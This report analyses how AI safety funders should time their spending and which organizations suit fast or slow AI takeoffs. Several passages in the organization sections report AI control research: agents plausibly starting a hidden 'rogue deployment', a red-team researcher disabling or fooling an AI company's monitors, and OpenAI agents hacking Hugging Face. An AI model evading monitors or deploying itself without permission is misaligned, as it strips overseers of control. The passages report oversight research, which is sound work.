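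4. Research (R) and influence (I) combine into preparedness, S = (γRᵖ + (1 − γ)Iᵖ)^(1/p). Here γ is the weight on research, and *p* measures how easily one can replace the other.
5. The chance of success if AGI arrives is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle of the curve.
6. The model multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives in each year, discounts later years by 2% a year, and adds up the results.

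A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. Cook chose the inputs and admitted to spending only about five minutes on some of them.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In the table, the first figure in each cell is roughly the best average yearly spending rate up to 2030, and the second is the gain over spending 4% a year indefinitely.

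| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%; gain 38% | 18%; gain 18% | 15%; gain 12% |
| Medium | 30%; gain 39% | 12%; gain 15% | 10%; gain 12% |
| Hard | 35%; gain 12% | 8%; gain 6% | 5%; gain 2% |

The gains are relative, so a 39% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. They are smaller, generally 5 to 15%, compared with spending exactly what the investments earn. Cook and Corlouer also gave inconsistent figures for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, with a gain of about 30% in one place and 15% in another.

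A harder problem raises the best spending rate if AGI is near, because the funder has to rush to reach the steep part of the success curve. It lowers the rate if AGI is far off, because the funder can save until it has enough money to get there. Wealth matters for the same reason. With ten times as much capital, the model's measure of success rose from 0.32 to 0.67, and the best spending rate was much higher.

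Cook later ran the model with most inputs drawn at random from ranges. The best constant spending rate in these runs was 4 to 6% a year. The best schedule with a single change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures came from few samples, but they are a better guide for someone unsure of the inputs than any one cell of the table.

This model counts training researchers and gaining trust as spending, though they could also count as saving. A second model by Cook and Corlouer treats skills, people, trust and money as a single stock of capacity. The funder can let that stock grow or "crunch", using it up on work that helps immediately. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan used 5 to 10% of capacity a year on crunching, and with later medians it used about 3% at most. Together, the two models support building capacity quickly more than emergency work years before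 AGI.

### The fire alarm

In Cook and Corlouer's main results, money left over when AGI arrives is worthless. They also considered a *fire alarm*, a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money. The measure of success rose by 36% when the funder could spend 10% of that money over six months, and by 56% when the funder could spend 20% over a year.

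The six months was a guess at how far a less cautious company would trail a leader holding back its AGI for safety reasons. The 10% was also a guess, with a range of 1 to 50%. Funders might doubt that the alarm was real, or be unable to sell assets and transfer money in time. Cook and Corlouer also expected late money to buy less research, because the most useful work might happen inside a few secure company labs. But by then funders would know what AGI looked like and could carry out a plan they had prepared earlier.

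Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropy, found that this part of the model wrongly makes the value of late spending depend on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer raised research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, to represent much worse returns for late spending. Spending of $800 million a year, counted in millions, gives 7.4 before the alarm (800 to the power 0.3) and 1.4 after it (800 to the power 0.05), so late spending does worse, as intended. Counted in billions, the same spending gives 0.94 and 0.99, so late spending does slightly better.

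Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, so the error doesn't affect them, but the 36% and 56% deserve little weight. The alarm's effect on earlier spending is also unclear. In the original results, the alarm made faster spending optimal, but Cook later thought good opportunities after an alarm would probably lower the best spending rate before it.

Trammell objected more broadly to modeling a single funder. Trammell thought the approach made sense for someone who controls the whole budget and whose choices don't affect what others do, but a donor who controls only part of it has to consider how other donors will act and respond. If the field should spend $1 billion this year, a donor may do best by saving everything when others already plan to spend that much, but should perhaps spend heavily when the others are all waiting. Cook called this a fair point but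 thought that donors with a common goal behave enough like one funder. Trammell also thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

The recommended rates are now mainly of historical interest. More than half of the effective altruism wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication. Giving has also grown beyond anything in their table, where even 35% of $4 billion in capital is $1.4 billion a year. The thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Whether that is a high or low share of today's capital depends on how much of the Anthropic founders' pledge will go to AI safety.

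### What it costs to be wrong about timing

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken belief about when AGI will arrive. A funder who was nearly certain of a forecast with a median date of 2039, and then became convinced of one with a median of 2027, could raise the measure of success by about 40% by changing its spending. The opposite correction gained about 20%. Changing the probability of either forecast by less than 10 percentage points gained almost nothing.

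The two-date comparison allows a similar calculation for takeoff speed instead of timelines. With even odds of a fast takeoff and an extra value of 3, holding a dollar is worth 2.03 on average. A funder who knew the speed in advance would spend the dollar before a fast takeoff and hold it otherwise, which is worth 2.3 on average. Knowing the speed adds about 14% in this example, or 10% if money has no extra value during takeoff.

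Michael Dickens had earlier built a simpler model that favored slower spending. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The donors don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If AGI arrives before they have funded enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend whatever is left on other good things.

In the model, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% of capital a year when the median AGI date was 2050. With a median 100 years away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median only ten years away, it was to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1 to 2% afterwards. The model assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

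Dickens's results differ from Cook and Corlouer's partly because the models value leftover money differently. In an early draft of Dickens's model, money had no use after AGI, and the donors spent far more each decade, sometimes everything they had. People who agree about the risk may therefore still disagree about how fast to spend because they have different views of how useful money will be later.

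### Saving to buy AI labor

That disagreement became practical in 2026, when AI wealth was growing quickly. In July, William MacAskill argued that donors should spend most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, rather than before it. He made the argument in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal podcast conversation with Tom Davidson about early-stage research. Manifund responded in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. In a draft Manifund had seen, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30 to 50% was better.

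Spread evenly over the period, those figures come to about 1.5% a year for MacAskill and 9 to 15% for Manifund. MacAskill's rate is half the peak rate in Dickens's model for AGI around 2050, though MacAskill expects AGI much sooner. If the explosion starts in 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher barring a slowdown, a donor who had spent only 5% by the end of 2029 might have saved through the period the reserve was meant for. A donor persuaded by MacAskill would do better to tie spending to what AI can do than to a date.

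MacAskill thinks investments that anticipate transformative AI could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original sum, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. If a donor could spend all of a tenfold return, and a dollar still did as much good as today, holding the money would be worthwhile even with an 85% chance that it became useless. A commenter on Manifund's reply objected that if such returns were easy to predict, far more people would already be buying the shares.

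Manifund accepted that investment returns could be very high, but argued that other donors' money would grow too. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year, when everyone else together gives the same amount, or wait until the money grows to $10 billion, when others might be giving $1 trillion a year. Waiting would reduce the donor's share of giving from half to about 1%. If the good done rises with the logarithm of total giving, giving now would do about 70 times as much good.

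The trillion-dollar figure comes from Manifund's assumption that $100 billion a year of giving is waiting to start, all of it held in AI stocks that will grow tenfold. An annual $100 billion looks too high for AI safety, since the Anthropic founders' entire pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price. If $10 billion a year were waiting instead, giving now would still do about seven times as much good as giving later. Giving later would then be better only if the same percentage increase in total funding did more than seven times as much good during takeoff as it does today.

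MacAskill thinks that money held in reserve might buy useful work during a sudden takeoff. Organizations now grow slowly because they struggle to hire, and AI that fully replaced human workers would remove that limit. Donors could pay AI researchers to work on protection against biological threats, information security, interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models), and neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics. MacAskill also expects a period of unusual bargains, as prices change and large institutions are slow to adapt.

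Some of these subjects could use money faster than others. AI systems could start working on philosophy within hours of payment, but better protection against pandemics needs laboratories, trials and factories. In a six-week takeoff, money for AI labor would mostly buy thinking and software. Donors would also compete for chips with AI companies that wanted the same labor to improve their own systems.

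One argument for spending now is that people may have less influence later. Manifund objected that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds much like letting AI take over. It preferred to expand the use of AI for good while people still have some control.

ScienceMon (2025) raised a similar question as an individual donor to global health in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*. In reply, Tristan Cook guessed that money would most likely be useless after AGI. He thought people would most likely be dead or powerless, and that a good outcome might be so strange that personal wealth meant little. Another participant thought AI could make human labor almost worthless and capital more important, which favors saving. A third expected that, unless takeoff lasted only hours to weeks, there would be a period when AI was transforming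 the economy but ordinary people could still influence the future. The case for reserves depends on that period, so it is weakest in the fastest takeoffs.

Reserves also can't reduce a danger that arrives before anyone spends them, so someone whose main aim is to prevent an AI takeover has more reason to give early. MacAskill has a different priority, because his January estimates put a future without AI takeover at only 4 to 7% of the best achievable value. On those estimates, most of the possible gain lies in improving how the future goes if humanity survives, and money spent during the explosion could still affect that.

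Some work takes time that money can't buy. Manifund argued that new organizations need months or years to work out what to do and to earn trust among their staff and from outsiders. Funders need time too, because they learn by making grants and checking the results. MacAskill shared this worry and acknowledged that the whole argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another.

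*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an earlier Forethought paper co-written by MacAskill, also argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. No amount of AI labor bought in the last month before the explosion would give a new institution a record of fair decisions.

The two sides come closest to agreement about current spending that lets a donor give more effectively at the crucial time. MacAskill distinguished this from ordinary donations and investments, and thought it would often be the best of the three. Manifund agreed but thought most ordinary donations had the same effect, because they create organizations that can use larger grants later. That is plausible for a new research group with room to grow, but less so for a one-time conference or an election campaign.

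Manifund also thought donors could already spend much more than MacAskill suggested. It pointed to the roughly $20 billion it expected campaigns to spend on the 2026 US elections, and half-jokingly proposed giving $100 million to its own regranting program, about twelve times what Manifund expects to move this year. But having places to send money doesn't mean the money would do much good there.

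MacAskill raised further objections to saving. Sudden large sums could attract people who mainly want the money, and a richer world might offer fewer good opportunities. Donors' values could also change while they wait. They could guard against that by irrevocably giving their money to independent foundations bound by a written constitution. MacAskill thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors, presumably because their gifts are too small to use up today's best opportunities.

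### Selling or keeping AI shares

Most holders of AI company shares can sell and donate the proceeds, sell and reinvest elsewhere, or keep the shares. People arguing about saving often treat the last two options as the same.

The case for selling investments to donate now is strongest for someone who supports small organizations. One donor calculated that $100,000 would increase a charity's funding by 9% this year but by only 1% next year, because so much new money was coming. If returns to funding are logarithmic, the donor's investment would have to grow about ninefold in a year for the later donation to do as much good. *What should we do about all this AI money?*, an article in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, predicts that hundreds of billions of dollars in AI wealth will soon become available, faster than anyone can absorb it. Good projects may then be scarcer than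 money, and an early donor could have started some of them.

Keeping money for a year gives a donor time to learn. Suppose $1 given to a favorite project today does as much good as $1.70 given to it in a year. A donor who had to support that project would need a 70% return to justify waiting. But the donor may find a better project during the year, so $1.40 that can go anywhere might do as much good as $1.70 tied to the favorite, and the required return would then be only 40%. The opposing argument is that donors learn mostly from the results of grants, so they would learn little if everyone waited.

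The case for selling and reinvesting depends on what other donors hold. Suppose all of the field's money is in one AI company's shares, which are equally likely to triple or to halve. A donor's dollar does a third as much good if the field becomes three times as rich, and twice as much if the field becomes half as rich. A dollar kept in the shares therefore does one unit of good either way. A dollar moved into cash does either a third of a unit or two units, which averages 1.17. Cash does more good on average, even though the shares have an expected gain of 75%.

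If half of the field's money were already in cash, the result would reverse, with a dollar in the shares doing 1.08 units of good on average and a dollar in cash 0.92. The first donors to move money from shares to cash therefore help the field most, and at some point it makes sense to stop. Another drawback of AI shares as a reserve is that they may be worth most in a fast takeoff, when donors have the least time to spend the proceeds.

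Donors who want to stay invested in AI could spread their money over chipmakers and several AI companies. Some propose borrowing to increase the expected return, but a temporary fall in prices could then force a sale just before takeoff. Owning any AI shares also gives people a reason to hope for an AI boom and play down the risks.

Many holders of Anthropic stock can't act on any of this yet. Before its listing, Anthropic planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering and was considering unusually long lock-ups, periods when insiders may not sell, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Many employees will be able to sell or give away more of their shares next spring. Until then, some could borrow against future giving or arrange a swap in which another donor funds AI safety now and the employee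 later funds that donor's preferred cause.

The choice of account also limits how a reserve can be spent. In the United States, a donor-advised fund gives an immediate tax deduction, but the money in it can go only to tax-deductible charities, which can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. One donor put a substantial part of their wealth into such a fund and regretted it within a year, having decided that the best opportunities lay outside these charities. A reserve for takeoff needs to be available for whatever turns out to be useful, including buying computing power from a company.

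### Making reserves usable in a short takeoff

A short takeoff leaves little time for ordinary grantmaking. The table gives an example for a takeoff lasting six weeks. The figure of 12 days for choosing and approving a grant comes from Coefficient Giving's quick grant to Jacob Tsimerman's institute, and the other figures are invented.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
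| Deciding that takeoff has begun | 7 days | 7 days |
| Choosing and approving a grant | 12 days | 1 day |
| Signing contracts and transferring money | 10 days | 1 day |
| Getting computing power and access to models | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time left for the work | 3 days | 32 days |

Preparation makes a big difference here, even though it doesn't help anyone recognize takeoff sooner. It can also cost little, because most of it is decisions and paperwork.

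A funder could approve emergency grants in advance by agreeing with a security team or a testing institute on what the recipient would do, how much it would receive and which event would release the money. No AI safety funder appears to have published such an agreement. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose there is a 20% chance that takeoff starts next year, and the chosen warning sign would appear 90% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. When the sign appears, the chance that takeoff has begun is only 53%. A funder that released everything at that point would waste much of its reserve nearly half the time. It could instead release a tenth at the first sign, enough for teams to start work, and the rest after a second, independent sign.

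**Computing contracts.** AI labor needs chips, whose price could rise steeply once many companies realize what AI can do. A funder could pay a yearly fee for the right to rent a fixed amount of computing power at today's price. Suppose computing power that costs $100 million today would cost $400 million during a takeoff, and there is a 20% chance of needing it next year. The right to rent at today's price then saves $60 million on average, so a fee of $5 million would be cheap. However, the provider might break the contract if paying damages were more profitable, or a government could take over the chips. Safety funders don't seem to have announced any such contracts.

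Chips are of limited use without a good model to run on them. During a fast takeoff, the leading company might keep its best models to itself, and outside donors couldn't buy their labor at any price. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that institutions are more likely to have access to such models in a slower takeoff.

AI companies say they will redirect their AI labor to alignment and security when AI starts to automate AI research. As of October 2025, however, none had committed to a specific fraction, according to the introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*. Competition could make it very hard to redirect labor when it would help most. A written commitment, such as a tenth of a company's AI labor for safety work and a further share for outside groups, might therefore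 be worth more to the field than a large reserve. Donors can pay for the negotiations over such a commitment and for outside groups to practice using AI labor.

Of the four preparations, **delegated authority** already exists on a small scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's regrantors can together approve $16 million to $20 million without asking the fund again. That is about 1% of what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. Manifund's regrantors add a little more. These budgets are for ordinary grants, so some of the money may already be spent when takeoff starts.

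Larger sums would need stronger safeguards, since an authorized person could panic, misread the evidence or believe a fake message. A funder could let any two of five named people release up to $50 million to recipients its board had already checked. It would also need to make sure that those people could reach each other and the bank if the usual systems failed. The independent foundations that MacAskill proposed for protecting donors' values would need a similar rule, because a board that meets every three months might not meet at all during a six-week takeoff.

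## Which organizations suit fast and slow takeoffs

Emergency money is useful only if some organization can turn it into work in time, and organizations differ greatly in how fast they can act. *Comparative advantage* means being better at one task than at another, relative to the other parties who could do them. An organization can have this advantage in a task even if someone else does it better.

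### How comparative advantage works

Suppose organizations A and B each have one unit of budget. A can produce either 10 units of work for a fast takeoff or 8 for a slow one, while B can produce either 2 for a fast takeoff or 6 for a slow one.

| Division of effort | Fast-takeoff work | Slow-takeoff work |
|---|---|---|
| Both split evenly | 6 | 7 |
| A puts three quarters into fast, B does only slow | 7.5 | 8 |
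| A does only fast, B does only slow | 10 | 6 |
| A does only slow, B does only fast | 2 | 8 |

Organization A is better than organization B at both kinds of work, but the second row still shows more of both than the first. To produce one more unit of fast-takeoff work, A gives up 0.8 units of slow-takeoff work and B gives up 3. The last row shows the output when each specializes in the wrong kind.

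How far an organization should specialize depends on the value of the work. Let *w* be the expected value of a unit of fast-takeoff work divided by that of a unit of slow-takeoff work, with each weighted by the probability of its scenario. A should do fast-takeoff work if *w* is above 0.8, and B should do it only if *w* is above 3. If fast takeoff has a 30% chance, *w* is between 0.8 and 3 when a unit of work does roughly 2 to 7 times as much good in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. People whose estimates of this multiple differ by a factor of three can therefore still agree on which organization should do which work. As fast-takeoff work accumulates, *w* falls, and A may do best to put only three quarters of its effort into fast-takeoff work.

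All this assumes the two budgets are fixed. A funder who could move B's budget to A without loss would get 10 units of fast-takeoff work and 8 of slow-takeoff work, which is better than anything in the table. Comparative advantage helps existing organizations choose their work, but it isn't a reason to fund the weaker organization. It matters to a funder when A can't grow quickly, or when B has something that money can't give A, such as a legal mandate.

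### Traits that decide fit

**Lead time** is the delay between starting a project and having something usable. A three-year project that starts today could help in a six-week takeoff four years from now, but not in one next year. Projects with long lead times therefore have to start well before a fast takeoff to be useful in it. Ajeya Cotra recommends starting such projects early, according to an interview summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026). Cotra's examples were physical defenses against biological threats and public agreement on options such as a treaty between the United States and China. AI labor can't remove all the delays in construction, negotiation and ratification.

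**Speed of response** is how quickly staff can drop their plans and deal with something unexpected. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit, published an investigation of the hack on August 26, at most eight weeks later. That is fast for research, but a six-week takeoff could have ended by then. OpenAI could have acted on the findings before publication, which is one reason to use investigators who already work with the company.

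**Access to AI companies** matters most when the strongest models exist only inside them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 of which METR did in partnership with the developers. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Organizations without permission can study only what companies release. In a slow takeoff they can wait for the release, but in a fast one companies may never release the strongest models.

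**Credibility with governments** matters because officials need a reason to believe a warning before they act on it. Building it takes repeated contact. A new organization could do that during a ten-year takeoff, but in a six-week takeoff, organizations would have only the credibility they had at the start.

The less an organization **depends on human staff**, the more it gains from AI labor. A year's work shrinks to about five weeks if AI can do 90% of it almost instantly, but to six months if AI can do half. Only the five-week version would fit into a six-week takeoff. Some work, such as persuading a skeptical minister, would barely speed up. The organization would also need good models, chips and people able to check the results.

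The table applies these traits to eight organizations or types of organization. The placements are judgments.

| Organization | Main work | Better suited to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Safeguards against AI that its developers can't trust | Fast | Works with companies on current models |
| METR | Independent assessment of AI companies and models | Fast, using tests it has already built | Access to unreleased models |
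| Resolution | Alignment theory and experiments | Fast, if it has grown enough beforehand | AI could do much of the work |
| Epoch AI | Public data on AI progress | Slow, with some value at any speed | Readers need time to act |
| Forethought | Research on how society should handle rapid progress | Preparation for either | Others have to carry out its ideas |
| MIRI | Plans and advocacy for halting superintelligence | Slow, or a long wait before takeoff | Agreements take time |
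| University center | Research and training | Slow | Students take years to train |
| Government institute | Testing and official advice | Either, if it keeps its experts | Authority that outsiders lack |

### Redwood Research and METR

In *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, Redwood Research expects AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks in the "coming years or decades", which could fit a fast or a slow takeoff. Redwood is best known for "AI control", which means limiting the harm AI can do even if it is trying to deceive its developers. It advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has worked with the UK's AI Security Institute.

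Part of the motivation for Redwood's work is a scenario in which a company is in a great hurry, and perhaps ten of its employees worry about losing control of AI and have about 3% of its computing power. They could use only safeguards that needed few resources and didn't slow down their colleagues. Critics doubt that ten people could get so much computing power, and think almost any useful safeguard would make somebody's job harder. But if such a team could achieve anything, it would need methods that outsiders had already developed. In a slow takeoff, companies would have more time to develop similar methods themselves, and commercial reasons to do so, so Redwood's comparative advantage is probably in preparing for a fast one.

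METR tries to publish early warnings because, it says, events could unfold too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), repeating such company-wide assessments is more promising than assessing each model when it is released to the public. That would matter in a fast takeoff, since a company might build several generations of models without releasing any.

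Access also let a METR researcher spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, a test no outsider could have run. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

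In exchange for access, METR accepts limits on what it can publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's estimate of a doubled pace had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Governments would have to act on a conclusion like this largely on trust, although in a slow takeoff other groups might eventually confirm it from released models. METR tries to protect that trust by taking no payment for assessments, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies.

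METR's tests also take a long time to prepare. In a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR said that its best-known measure, the length of task that AI can complete, was close to its upper limit, and that it expected to be running the replacement over the following 6 to 18 months. In a fast takeoff, METR would have to rely on existing tests, some of which might already be too easy for the newest models.

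### Resolution

Resolution is a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Its researchers come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect an AI that behaves well in tests to behave well outside them. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and expects most of its impact to come from getting AI to do much of the research.

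Resolution gives two reasons for being large, and both depend on time being short. First, separate groups that share ideas every six months would do so only about six times in three years, while researchers in one building can talk every week. Second, a large organization can spread the cost of security over many projects, and AI companies may give access to their best models only to groups with good security.

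This plan suits a fast takeoff in which Resolution already has its staff, chips and access to models. If takeoff starts next spring, Resolution will still be hiring. It isn't confident that automated research will work in time, because AI makes mistakes that are hard to catch when the only check is an expert's judgment. It hopes combining theory with experiments will provide two separate checks.

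Its founders considered joining an AI company, which would have made access to models easier. They stayed independent partly because they might find only obstacles to making superintelligence safe, and thought they could speak out about that more easily from outside. They also believed that company safety teams had settled on too few approaches, and feared being drawn into urgent short-term work. Their independence makes the field's research more varied, but in a fast takeoff they would still need a company's permission to use its newest models.

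### Epoch AI, Forethought and MIRI

Epoch AI collects data on computing power, model performance and the economics of AI, and published over a hundred outputs in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, so its data can help only if others have time to read and use it, which makes Epoch better suited to a slow takeoff. But measurements begun years earlier could also help people recognize a fast takeoff in its first weeks.

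Epoch AI's *Funders* explains that Epoch AI invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more to spend when its work matters most. Like other holders of AI shares, it would have little time to use the gains in a fast takeoff, although it could spend some on AI labor.

When Forethought began, its founders thought AI would most likely be doing most AI research within two to eight years. They were less definite about takeoff, describing the transition to superintelligence as potentially rapid. Forethought's *Careers* defines its mission as preparing for an intelligence explosion by researching what to do and encouraging people to act. A few researchers can write a new analysis fairly quickly, so the delay comes mostly from the people who have to act on it. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for money for fellowships and events to help turn ideas into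 real changes.

How long a recommendation takes to put into practice depends on its subject. Forethought planned to study how AI models should behave, and a company could apply a finished recommendation the next time it trained a model. Reforming a public institution could take years. Forethought's work on some subjects may therefore be well suited to a fast takeoff, and its work on others to a slow one.

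In 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI one of its main aims. If the halt is meant to prevent takeoff altogether, it must be in place before takeoff begins, so MIRI's chances depend more on timelines than on takeoff speed. The aim is then compatible with the sharp acceleration in AI progress that MIRI long expected, even though international agreements of this kind usually take years.

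MIRI has also tried to respond more quickly. MIRI (2025) planned to produce less new material in 2026, use its existing material to support others raising the alarm, and spend more time reacting to the news. An alarming incident might make politicians receptive for only a few weeks. MIRI continued its slower work too, and its *Announcing* (2026) reported six new papers from its technical governance team.

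MIRI (2025) wants at least two years of reserves so that it can start long projects. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, which would last 15 months at its median 2026 budget of $8 million.

### Universities and government institutes

Universities are badly placed to start new research during a fast takeoff. In March 2026, Ohio State University's data institute, TDAI, held a seminar to introduce its faculty to funding from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (TDAI, *Event Recap*, 2026). A professor who applied for a grant afterwards would have to wait for a decision and then recruit students, whose doctorates might take five years. Professors who already have the right expertise could still advise a government or company within days.

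Universities have their clearest comparative advantage in training researchers. Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentorship, and worries that this could reduce opportunities for young researchers. Even if its scientists would make better supervisors than most professors, a week they spent supervising would probably set back urgent research more than a week of a professor's time would. But training new researchers mostly helps if there are several more years, so in a fast takeoff that begins soon, it would be better for professors to do research themselves.

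The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it can brief ministers with an authority that nonprofits lack. It has also raised outside money for its Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for independent research. The backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and philanthropic funders. OpenAI committed $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

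Keeping experts is harder. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government AI safety institutes had struggled to retain staff. By then Resolution had recruited the UK institute's chief scientist and several of its researchers. Comparative advantage could justify some of this movement, since alignment research, unlike official advice, can happen outside government. But to give that advice, the institute needs enough people who understand the newest models, and a minister couldn't wait for it to hire them in the first week of a fast takeoff.

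### What the large grants assume

Coefficient Giving made large grants to three of these organizations in 2025–26.

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | About $23 million |
| Resolution | $160 million | None announced | Unknown |

The length of a grant mainly shows when the funder wants to reconsider it. Redwood's two-year grant would suit a funder who expected a fast takeoff in 2027, but also one who expected a slow takeoff and wanted to review Redwood's work in 2028. Epoch's extra year doesn't imply that the funder expects a slower takeoff, since Coefficient also gave three years of support to BlueDot Impact, a training organization.

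The grants rely on takeoff not starting immediately. Coefficient Giving argued that organizations need time to hire and make plans, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It is encouraging grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. If a fast takeoff began within a few months, much of that growth would come too late.

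The opposite risk is that a grant ends too early. In a post published in April, an author on Redwood's blog put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15% (Redwood Research, 2026). On that estimate, Redwood's two-year grant will probably run out before full automation. The estimate predates METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so the author might now give higher odds.

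Long grants can also act as reserves. If Redwood and Epoch spend evenly and a fast takeoff starts one year into their grants, Redwood will have about $35 million left and Epoch about $45 million, both for teams that already exist. But Epoch lists only $22.7 million from Coefficient for general support in October 2026, almost exactly a third of its grant, which suggests yearly payments. If so, Coefficient could still hold most of the remaining money when takeoff began, and Epoch might have to wait for it. A clause letting grantees draw later payments early would remove that delay.

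Resolution's grant is already partly conditional. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is the base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Paying more as the organization grows makes sense in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, Resolution might hire nobody and suddenly need a great deal of computing power, so the conditions would have to allow for that. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, which is quick for $160 million. At that speed, a new organization that first contacted Coefficient at the start of a six-week takeoff would get its money only as the takeoff ended.

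### A short-timelines team inside one funder

A single funder can also have specialized teams. Claire Zabel's team at Coefficient Giving, AI Short Timelines Special Projects, finds and carries out initiatives in case transformative AI comes soon. Zabel previously ran teams on biosecurity and on bringing people into work on catastrophic risks, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*.

One argument for a specialist team is that near-term plans are easier to make. A commenter on *Broad timelines* pointed out that less will change in the near term, and thought that concrete, immediate problems help people think more clearly. A specialist team can also ignore projects that mature in 2032, while Coefficient's themed teams hedge across timelines and have to compare those projects with everything else. Because all these teams are part of Coefficient, it can see where their work overlaps,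 which is much harder for separate foundations.

A division by timelines overlaps with one by takeoff speed if early AI makes a fast takeoff more likely, as Forethought expects, but only partly. These invented probabilities show the gap:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 30% | 20% |
| Late AI | 15% | 35% |

A team for early AI would cover two thirds of the chance of a fast takeoff. The themed teams would have to cover the remaining third, in which a fast takeoff begins later, and they might not make it anyone's job. Even if all its plans assumed a fast takeoff, the early-AI team would face a slow one 40% of the time. It could prepare for both by keeping one set of plans for an early takeoff lasting weeks and another for one lasting years.

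In September 2026 Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for early ideas, $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and up to $200 million or more for expansion. It also pays a bounty for successful referrals and uses scouts to look for founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares the institutions that AI needs with aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's independent auditors.

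Most of those institutions work by inspecting the same companies repeatedly, which suits a slow takeoff. Accident investigators are the most likely to help in a fast one, if they already have access to company records. New organizations start with no track record, so Tailwind depends on at least a year or two before takeoff. Coefficient hopes to attract founders from the leading AI companies. These founders would bring valuable knowledge but give up inside access that might be their main advantage in a fast takeoff.

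### Changing course

An organization's fit with a takeoff scenario can change. MIRI moved toward policy in 2023 because public discussion had improved and government action seemed more likely. Staff also move between organizations. METR's staff list includes Ryan Greenblatt, whom Coefficient described in September as Redwood's chief scientist, so a funder who chose an organization for one person's skills may have to reassess that choice.

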